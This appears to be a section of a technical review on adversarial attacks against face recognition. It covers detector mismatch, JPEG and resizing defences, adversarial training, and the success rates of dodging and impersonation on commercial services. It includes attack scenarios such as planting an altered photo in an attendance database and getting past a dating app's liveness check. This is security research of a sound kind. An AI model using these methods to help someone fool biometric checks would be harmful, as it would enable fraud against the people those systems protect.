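Most transfer experiments give every model the same preprocessed face. A real system uses its own detector, which may draw a tighter or looser box than the attacker's. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used ArcFace both to compute the attacks and to test them, and varied only the preprocessing, with seven face detectors and four ways of resizing. They used 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people and tested only dodging, with thresholds at a FAR of 0.05.

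The table gives the momentum attack's dodging rates, in per cent, for five of the detectors. Each row is the detector the attacker assumed, and each column is the one the system used.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | CenterFace | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 69 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| OpenCV | 93 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| Dlib | 64 | 32 | 100 | 88 | 59 |
| CenterFace | 67 | 31 | 88 | 100 | 62 |
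| RetinaFace | 99 | 68 | 97 | 94 | 100 |

The lowest rate in the study was 22%, for the LowKey attack against a system that used OpenCV to detect faces. The same attack always succeeded when the detectors matched. A detector mismatch can therefore matter as much as a change of face model, although many pairs of detectors were similar enough that the rate stayed above 90%.

A short calculation shows why a different crop weakens the attack. For a small change, the effect on the score is roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. The attack moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps, so all the contributions add up. A different crop places the face at another size and position on the network's input grid, which alters the fine pattern of the gradient. Let $g'$ be the new gradient, traced back to the photograph's pixels, and let $p$ be the share of its total size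 where the sign still agrees with the old one. The effect is then

$$\epsilon\,\lVert g'\rVert_1\,(2p-1)$$

If three quarters still agree, half the effect remains. If only half agree, nothing remains.

Croft and colleagues found that ArcFace's attention maps also changed with the crop. But in a test with images made for CenterFace, the overlap between two detectors' boxes accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the loss of strength.

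Differences in threshold probably account for some of the pattern in the table, including part of OpenCV's apparent resistance. Images made for MTCNN had an average similarity of 0.30 to the person's other photographs when the system used Dlib, and 0.17 when it used OpenCV. Higher similarity should make dodging harder, yet the images dodged the Dlib system 97% of the time and the OpenCV system only 69%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, and the one for Dlib must have been much stricter than the one for OpenCV.

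The alteration can also move the face detector's box. In the main tests, Croft and colleagues kept the box found on the original photograph. When they reran MTCNN on the altered images, the new box overlapped the old one by about 93%, and this small shift raised the momentum attack's average similarity to the original from −0.16 to 0.00. Attacks tested on fixed crops are therefore somewhat weaker in a complete system.

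Croft and colleagues conclude that the resizing method matters little. This held for most combinations, but the momentum attack barely worked when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing. The attacked images scored between 0.87 and 0.99 against the originals. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and ignores their neighbours, so the attack probably altered too few pixels.

An attacker can prepare for an unknown detector by averaging over several. With five random choices of detector and four random resizings in each step, the transfer rate of the momentum attack made for MTCNN rose from 69% to 89% against OpenCV. The pool of detectors apparently included the ones used in the test, so this result doesn't show how well the attack would work against a detector outside the pool. The study also doesn't cover impersonation. If impersonation needs more accurate guidance than dodging,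 a mismatched crop should lower its transfer rate more.

### JPEG compression and random resizing

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. Adversarial noise often consists of fine patterns, so compression may erase part of it. In RobFR's white-box tests, a system with JPEG compression kept an accuracy of 99.6% on LFW. The iterative attack needed a median maximum change of 2.77 for dodging and 2.23 for impersonation against this system. Against the five undefended models with the IResNet50 design, it needed 1.41 to 1.78 for dodging and 0.92 to 1.41 for impersonation.

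Compression made almost no difference against C&W, which searches for the smallest successful change. The medians with compression, 0.75 for dodging and 0.67 for impersonation, fall within the range for the undefended models.

Randomly resizing the image and padding its edges looked like a much better defence. The iterative attack then needed 4.56 to dodge and 4.77 to impersonate, while accuracy was still 99.4%. An attacker who averaged over many random resizings might need less. *FACESEC* notes that many defences have failed once attackers adapted to them.

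These white-box figures don't show how compression changes transfer. An image that barely crosses the threshold on an unseen verifier may fail after compression, but an attacker can include compression among the random transformations used during the attack.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the network itself. During training, an attack alters each photograph so as to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered versions:

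$$\min_{\omega}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\eta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\bigl(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $\omega$ denotes the network's parameters, $\eta_i$ is the change made to photograph $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the person in the photograph. This attack can use class labels because the people in the training set have them.

Yang and colleagues trained six models this way with a budget of 8. The table shows the median maximum change that the iterative attack needed when it had full access to each model. "AT" means adversarial training, and TRADES is a variant of it. The last four models use the same losses as SphereFace, ArcFace, CosFace and AM-IR.

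| Model | Accuracy on LFW (%) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR (undefended) | 99.7 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| SphereFace-AT | 88.9 | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2 | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| AM-AT | 85.0 | 9.88 | 10.64 |

Dodging required about six times as large a change against ArcFace-AT as against ArcFace-IR, and impersonation about nine times as large. The median required change is above 8 for every defended model, so even with full access, this attack would fail on more than half of the pairs at the budget used in RobFR's transfer tests. However, the defended models' accuracy of 85% to 91% means roughly 520 to 900 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs, compared with about 24 at 99.6%.

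On the four models with margin losses, impersonation needed a larger change than dodging, whereas the opposite was true of almost every undefended model. With the momentum attack, ArcFace-AT required a change of 11.84 for impersonation and 10.19 for dodging. This may be partly because the models lost accuracy. When a model separates people poorly, more genuine pairs sit close to the threshold, so a small change is enough to dodge.

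### Transfer to adversarially trained verifiers

The best evidence on transfer comes from the BPFA experiments, in which Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tested attacks computed on their four public models against adversarially trained versions of those models. Over the twelve pairings of different models, the average success rate of impersonation with diverse inputs fell from 42% to 14% on LFW. Transfer between the most similar models fell the most. Images made on MobileFace fooled the ordinary IRSE50 97.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 16.9%.

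The dodging tests used only FaceNet as the surrogate. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate on the ordinary model, then on its adversarially trained version. The two rows can't be compared directly because the dodging attack also used momentum and dropout and had a more lenient threshold.

| Goal | FaceNet | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 100 → 30.2 | 18.2 → 10.1 | 30.7 → 15.5 | 17.2 → 17.8 |
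| Dodging | 100 → 89.2 | 45.8 → 7.5 | 29.2 → 12.2 | 41.6 → 48.5 |

Adversarial training protected MobileFace and IRSE50 well against both dodging and impersonation. On IR152, it didn't help against impersonation and made dodging more successful. With BPFA added, the dodging success rate on IR152 rose from 57.1% to 70.4%. This may be because the trained model gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people, so keeping the same false accept rate (FAR) required a stricter threshold, which makes dodging easier.

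Protection against one kind of attack may fail against another. *FACESEC* retrained its fixed-list systems on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles, then tested them against white-box dodging attacks. The retrained VGGFace resisted glasses and stickers in more than 70% of cases, but patterned masks still dodged four of the five retrained systems over 70% of the time. On FaceNet, by contrast, retraining cut the mask's success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers.

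### What the operator can choose

An operator can change the threshold without touching the network, but a stricter one that stops more impersonations also lets more dodges through.

As an invented example, suppose that transferred impersonation images score 0.30 on average against the chosen identity, and that transferred dodging images score 0.30 on average against the source person. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, the success rates are:

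| Cosine threshold | Impersonation (%) | Dodging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 80 |

Impersonation is a greater threat than dodging to a bank that uses faces for login. The bank can guard against it with a strict threshold, but will then reject more customers. Police who search for people on a watchlist are more concerned about dodging, which a lenient threshold makes harder, though it also causes more false alarms.

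An operator can also make both attacks harder by using a network that differs from the popular public models, or a detector that crops faces in an unusual way. Both measures work only while attackers don't know about them or can't imitate them. Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy, but the accuracy RobFR measured for it would be too low for a bank or a border gate. A brief search found no defence from 2025 or 2026 tested against both dodging and impersonation, though some may exist.

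An operator with staff can also set two thresholds and have a person check the image pairs that score between them. With thresholds of 0.20 and 0.40 in the invented example, each attack would get past the software without human review 20% of the time, and a person would check the other attack images that score between the thresholds. Small alterations barely change how a face looks to people, so a careful checker would have a good chance of catching either attack. The checks would take staff time, because many genuine pairs would also score between the thresholds.

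## Measured success on commercial face-comparison services

Many operators rent face recognition from a cloud company instead of running their own network. The customer sends two photographs to a comparison service, which finds the faces, compares them and returns a similarity score. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba (as Aliyun) and Megvii (as Face++) have offered such services. Outsiders don't know what network, training photographs or preprocessing a service uses, so these services are more realistic unseen verifiers than public models.

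### Who sets the threshold

A similarity score becomes a yes or no only when somebody applies a threshold, and that is often the customer. When Zhong and Deng tested Face++ in 2020, it returned three thresholds with every score, for FARs of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Huang and colleagues list the thresholds that three services recommended around 2025:

| Service | FAR 0.001 | FAR 0.0001 | FAR 0.00001 |
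|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 61 | 69 | 75 |
| Tencent | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Face++ | 62.3 | 69.1 | 74.0 |

The choice among these thresholds can greatly change the reported success rate. In one test by Huang and colleagues, the momentum attack succeeded at impersonation on Aliyun 72.3% of the time at a threshold of 61 but 36.7% at 69, with the same images and scores. They note that similar studies often use the threshold for a FAR of 0.001, the most lenient of the three, which gives the highest impersonation rates.

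### Impersonation on Face++ in 2020

Zhong and Deng attacked Face++ with three ensembles, each of three ResNet-50 networks. The networks in an ensemble were trained on the same photographs but with different loss functions. Every attack used momentum and diverse inputs with a budget of 10. The table gives the impersonation rates, in per cent, first without dropout in the surrogates and then with it.

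| Training photographs | FAR 0.00001 | FAR 0.0001 | FAR 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 51.9 → 56.7 | 67.2 → 69.8 | 80.5 → 83.8 |
| VGGFace2 | 67.2 → 71.3 | 77.0 → 80.5 | 86.5 → 88.3 |
| MS1M | 68.5 → 73.7 | 76.3 → 81.7 | 83.6 → 88.4 |

More than half of the images succeeded even at the strictest threshold. At a FAR of 0.001, the success rates with dropout are close to those between Zhong and Deng's own networks, where the same methods averaged 88% to 91%. However, the attacks between their own networks used one surrogate instead of three.

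The threshold affected the results far more than dropout did. The WebFace ensemble's success rate fell by 27 to 29 points between the most lenient threshold and the strictest, while dropout never added more than about five. The surrogate's training photographs mattered more at strict thresholds, where the altered image had to come very close to the chosen identity. Without dropout, the MS1M ensemble was ahead of the WebFace one by 17 points at a FAR of 0.00001 but by only 3 points at 0.001.

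The paper doesn't give the number of pairs for this test. All 18 rates are within 0.01 points of a multiple of 0.1%, which is consistent with 1,000 pairs. With that many pairs, each rate would have a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so the smallest gain from dropout (1.8 points) could be chance. However, dropout helped in all nine comparisons.

### An altered copy of Labeled Faces in the Wild

Zhong and Deng built their altered dataset, TALFW, so that others could test a system without computing any attacks. LFW's standard test uses 7,701 photographs in 6,000 pairs. They altered 4,069 of these photographs, choosing a small set that together appear in as many pairs as possible. They computed each alteration on a cropped face using private models, then mapped it back onto the full photograph so that a service could apply its own detector and cropping.

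The researchers submitted the original and altered photographs to four services, making one call for each score. The table also includes two public models for comparison. All figures are accuracy in per cent, as published in 2020.

| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| Four services combined | 99.65 | 72.33 |
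| ArcFace (100 layers) | 99.82 | 63.45 |
| SphereFace | 99.27 | 62.47 |

The results don't separate dodging from impersonation. Half of the pairs show one person and half show two, so the overall error rate is the average of the rates for the two kinds of pair. Amazon's 30.7% could come from about 15% for dodging and 46% for impersonation, or the reverse.

An accuracy of 70% is also only 20 points better than guessing, which gives 50%. LFW's usual protocol chooses the most accurate threshold on nine tenths of the pairs and applies it to the remaining tenth. If Zhong and Deng also followed it for the altered photographs, each system got a new threshold suited to the attack. An operator who kept the old threshold could have seen a larger fall in accuracy.

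Combining the four services gave little protection against the attack. On unaltered photographs, the combination was more accurate than any single service, which suggests that some of their mistakes differed. On TALFW, the combination's accuracy was less than one percentage point above the services' average of 71.5%, so the attack must have caused many of the same errors on all four.

The order of the four services is exactly reversed between the two columns, though four are too few to establish a pattern. Amazon was the most accurate on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on altered ones, while Face++ was the opposite.

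All four services did better on TALFW than the two public models in the table. Ordinary image processing might account for some of this. A ResNet-50 scored 54.2% on TALFW with no defense, 73.9% with heavy JPEG compression, and 78.0% with blurring. A service that compresses or smooths uploads for other reasons would get some of this protection.

Adversarial training gave the best result on TALFW, at 82.2%. The network's accuracy on ordinary LFW was still 99.6%, far better than the 85% to 91% that Yang and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained models. Zhong and Deng only considered settings that kept LFW accuracy at or above about 99%, so their training was probably milder. Mild training may be usable in practice, though the TALFW images were not computed to defeat the defended network.

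### Both goals on Microsoft's service

Of these service tests, only the RobFR benchmark reports separate success rates for dodging and impersonation. Yang and colleagues used landmark-guided cutout to compute adversarial images on four public models (ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace), then sent the images to Microsoft's and Tencent's services. On Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded.

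The service's errors on unaltered images can explain little of either success rate. It classified 98.8% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly at the same threshold, so at most 2.4% of pairs for either goal would have counted as successes without an attack.

Dodging's 12-point lead over impersonation is more convincing because the threshold was low, which makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. Yang and colleagues used 0.326, the most accurate threshold on LFW, whereas a later study of the same service used 0.5. If the service's scale did not change between the two studies, the lead would have been larger at 0.5.

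Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but the paper shows its results only in a chart. The threshold was 51.23, close to the value Tencent later recommended for a FAR of 0.0001. A threshold that strict would make impersonation hard but dodging easier, so it can't alone explain why the service resisted both.

### Images from 2018 tested again in 2020

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied dodging as a way to protect privacy. Its tool alters the faces in a photograph before the user uploads it to social media, so that the platform can't automatically tag the people in it. The tool computes a change on a surrogate model and multiplies it by a chosen factor, which makes the change more visible but more likely to work on other systems.

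In August 2018, researchers tested photographs of Matt Damon, altered to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio, on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They rescaled the similarity scores to a 0–1 range and counted a dodge when the score for a match with Damon fell below 0.5. With one attack, dodging required an overall change to the image of about 4.5 on Amazon, 6 on Microsoft and 12 on Face++, in the researchers' units.

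They submitted the same images to the same services again in August 2020. The images still worked on all three, though to varying degrees. Such repeat tests are rare, and this one shows that an alteration can keep working for at least two years.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that the companies had not deployed defences against altered images. Their evidence is weak because the charts cover only one pair of actors. A company might also have deployed a defence that failed on these images.

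A second test used 30 pairings of six celebrities and measured how often the service's three best matches still included the right person. Lower percentages mean better protection. The table shows these percentages for one attack at four multiplication factors.

| Service | × 1.8 | × 3.4 | × 5.0 | × 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 96 | 78 | 54 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 78 | 34 | 16 | 6 |
| Amazon | 95 | 75 | 55 | 35 |

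Thirty yes-or-no results can't average 54% or 95%, so it's unclear how many comparisons each figure represents.

Amazon's service was the easiest to dodge in the threshold test and the hardest at the largest factor in this one. The two tests used different surrogates and different criteria for a dodge. A small drop in score can take a photograph below a threshold while the right person still scores higher than everyone else. The threshold is also open to dispute, because the 2018 test used 50 on Amazon's scale of 0 to 100, while a 2025 paper gives the default as 80. At 80, smaller changes would have counted as dodges.

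The researchers also asked 167 people to rate portraits altered with factors of 1.4 to 2.4. About 40% of them were willing to upload at least one of the altered portraits. But at a factor of 1.8, every service usually still ranked the right person among its three best matches. Changes that people would accept may therefore not protect them from a search, though the comparison is rough because the portraits came from a different surrogate.

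### Ten attacks on three services

Huang and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in 2025. They compared their own attack, AdvFaceGAN, with nine earlier ones on Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. The earlier attacks included AT3D, the 3D-mesh method from 2023, which they tested as a digital mask over the eyes and nose. They tested each attack on 1,000 LFW pairs.

The table gives impersonation rates, in per cent, for six of the ten attacks. The first figure in each cell uses the service's recommended threshold for a FAR of 0.001, and the second uses the one for 0.0001.

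| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.3 / 36.7 | 67.3 / 51.2 | 77.5 / 67.2 |
| AT3D | 48.0 / 11.2 | 68.7 / 41.6 | 79.9 / 59.0 |
| *Sibling-Attack* | 94.7 / 82.0 | 92.7 / 85.2 | 96.1 / 92.0 |
| AdvFaceGAN | 93.5 / 79.3 | 88.2 / 76.5 | 95.3 / 89.8 |
| DiffAM | 3.7 / 0 | 30.5 / 11.5 | 31.5 / 14.1 |
| C&W | 0.2 / 0 | 6.1 / 1.7 | 9.2 / 2.7 |

Pairs that would have matched without the attack barely affect these figures. When Huang and colleagues checked the lenient thresholds on another set of photographs, all three services rejected nearly every pair showing two different people.

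The threshold even changes which service looks safer, so results at one threshold are not enough to rank the two. Tencent's service resisted the momentum attack better than Aliyun's at a FAR of 0.001 but much worse at 0.0001. The same reversal occurred with *Sibling-Attack*.

DiffAM's rates here are much lower than its 75.8% average on four open models. That test used a FAR of 0.01, ten times the FAR of the easier threshold here, and Huang and colleagues also changed DiffAM's surrogates. C&W, which keeps its changes as small as possible, fooled its surrogate every time but almost never fooled a service.

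The table compares complete attacks, so it can't isolate the effect of any one technique. AdvFaceGAN learned from eight face models, while the momentum attack used one. The attacks also changed the images by different amounts. According to the paper's image measurements, a typical colour value moved by about 6 units in the momentum and AdvFaceGAN images, 14 in the *Sibling-Attack* images and 19 in the AT3D images. *Sibling-Attack* had the highest success rates on all three services, but it changed the images more than twice as much as AdvFaceGAN did.

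The 2023 paper on *Sibling-Attack* reported a 96.1% success rate on Face++ for LFW pairs. Huang and colleagues later measured the same rate at a FAR of 0.001 with the method's published settings. This is a loose comparison, because an exact match is partly luck and the two tests may have used different thresholds, but it gives no sign that Face++ had become harder to fool with this attack.

AdvFaceGAN clearly leads when the image also has to match the source person. At the stricter thresholds, 58.4% to 68.3% of its images matched both people, compared with 16.5% to 51.5% for *Sibling-Attack*. On Aliyun, about four in five of the successful *Sibling-Attack* impersonations no longer matched the source.

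Huang and colleagues tested their attendance scenario on Aliyun with one altered photograph. It scored 72, 73 and 69 against three other photographs of the employee, and Aliyun recommended a score of at least 69 for adding a photograph to someone's record. A new photograph of the outsider then scored 70 against the altered one, just above the default search threshold of 67.87. All four scores were below Aliyun's strictest recommended threshold of 75, which would have stopped the attack at both steps.

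### A single batch of 100 comparisons

Unlike the attacks above, the one Kim and colleagues describe in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* uses a small number of replies from the service. They tested impersonation on CompareFaces, Amazon's comparison service, with a single query of 100 face images. The query was "non-adaptive", meaning no image in it depended on an earlier reply. More than 93% of the resulting faces matched the chosen identity at Amazon's default threshold of 80%.

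The results again depend heavily on the threshold. At most 13.7% of the pairs scored above 99%, the level that Amazon suggests for law enforcement.

The 2023 work on visible patches allowed 500 times as many queries for one impersonation. However, the newer method needs scores, which a service that returned only "same" or "different" would not provide.

The 93% isn't directly comparable with the transfer rates. Kim and colleagues generate a new face with whatever attributes they want, such as a different gender from the chosen identity, while most transfer attacks must start from a particular photograph and stay close to it. Kim and colleagues argue that transfer alone gives lower success rates. AdvFaceGAN's transfer attacks also exceeded 90% on some services at a FAR of 0.001, but nobody has tested the two approaches on the same service with the same people.

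Querying the service is less suitable for someone trying to dodge recognition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues rejected this approach partly because it can begin by sending the original photograph to the company the user wants to avoid. With transfer, the user can prepare the image privately but gets no warning if it will fail.

### From a comparison service to a real system

In all of these tests, researchers submitted image files. A phone or a bank's login system takes a picture with its own camera and may run a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a real person is present. High success rates on a comparison service therefore don't mean the same images would unlock a phone or a bank account.

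A liveness check protects only the new picture, though. In the attendance scenario, the altered photograph is already in the database and the outsider is a live person in front of the camera. Kim and colleagues report a similar result on a dating app. They registered generated faces as profile pictures, and the accounts passed the app's live face check even though the person on camera differed visibly from the profile, for example in gender. They don't say how many accounts they tried, so the result shows the attack is possible but not how often it works.

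Companies can also replace the network behind a service without telling customers, and researchers can't go back to the old version. Even tests from about the same time can disagree. In 2020, Zhong and Deng measured Microsoft's accuracy on unaltered LFW images at 98.12%, while Yang and colleagues measured 98.8%, a difference of about 40 pairs. The service may have changed between the tests, or the groups may have chosen thresholds differently.

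Access to the services can also change. Microsoft announced in 2022 that customers would have to apply to use its face recognition features, which makes the earlier tests harder to repeat. The newest of these measurements were published in 2025 and may not describe the services as of October 2026.

Researchers also choose which services to test and which results to report. Face++ appears in four of these studies. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list it as free, while Microsoft and Amazon charged a tenth of a cent per query. Face++ was also the easiest of the three services to fool in 19 of 20 comparisons by Huang and colleagues (ten attacks, each at two thresholds). Impersonation rates measured only on Face++ therefore probably overstate the risk on other services.
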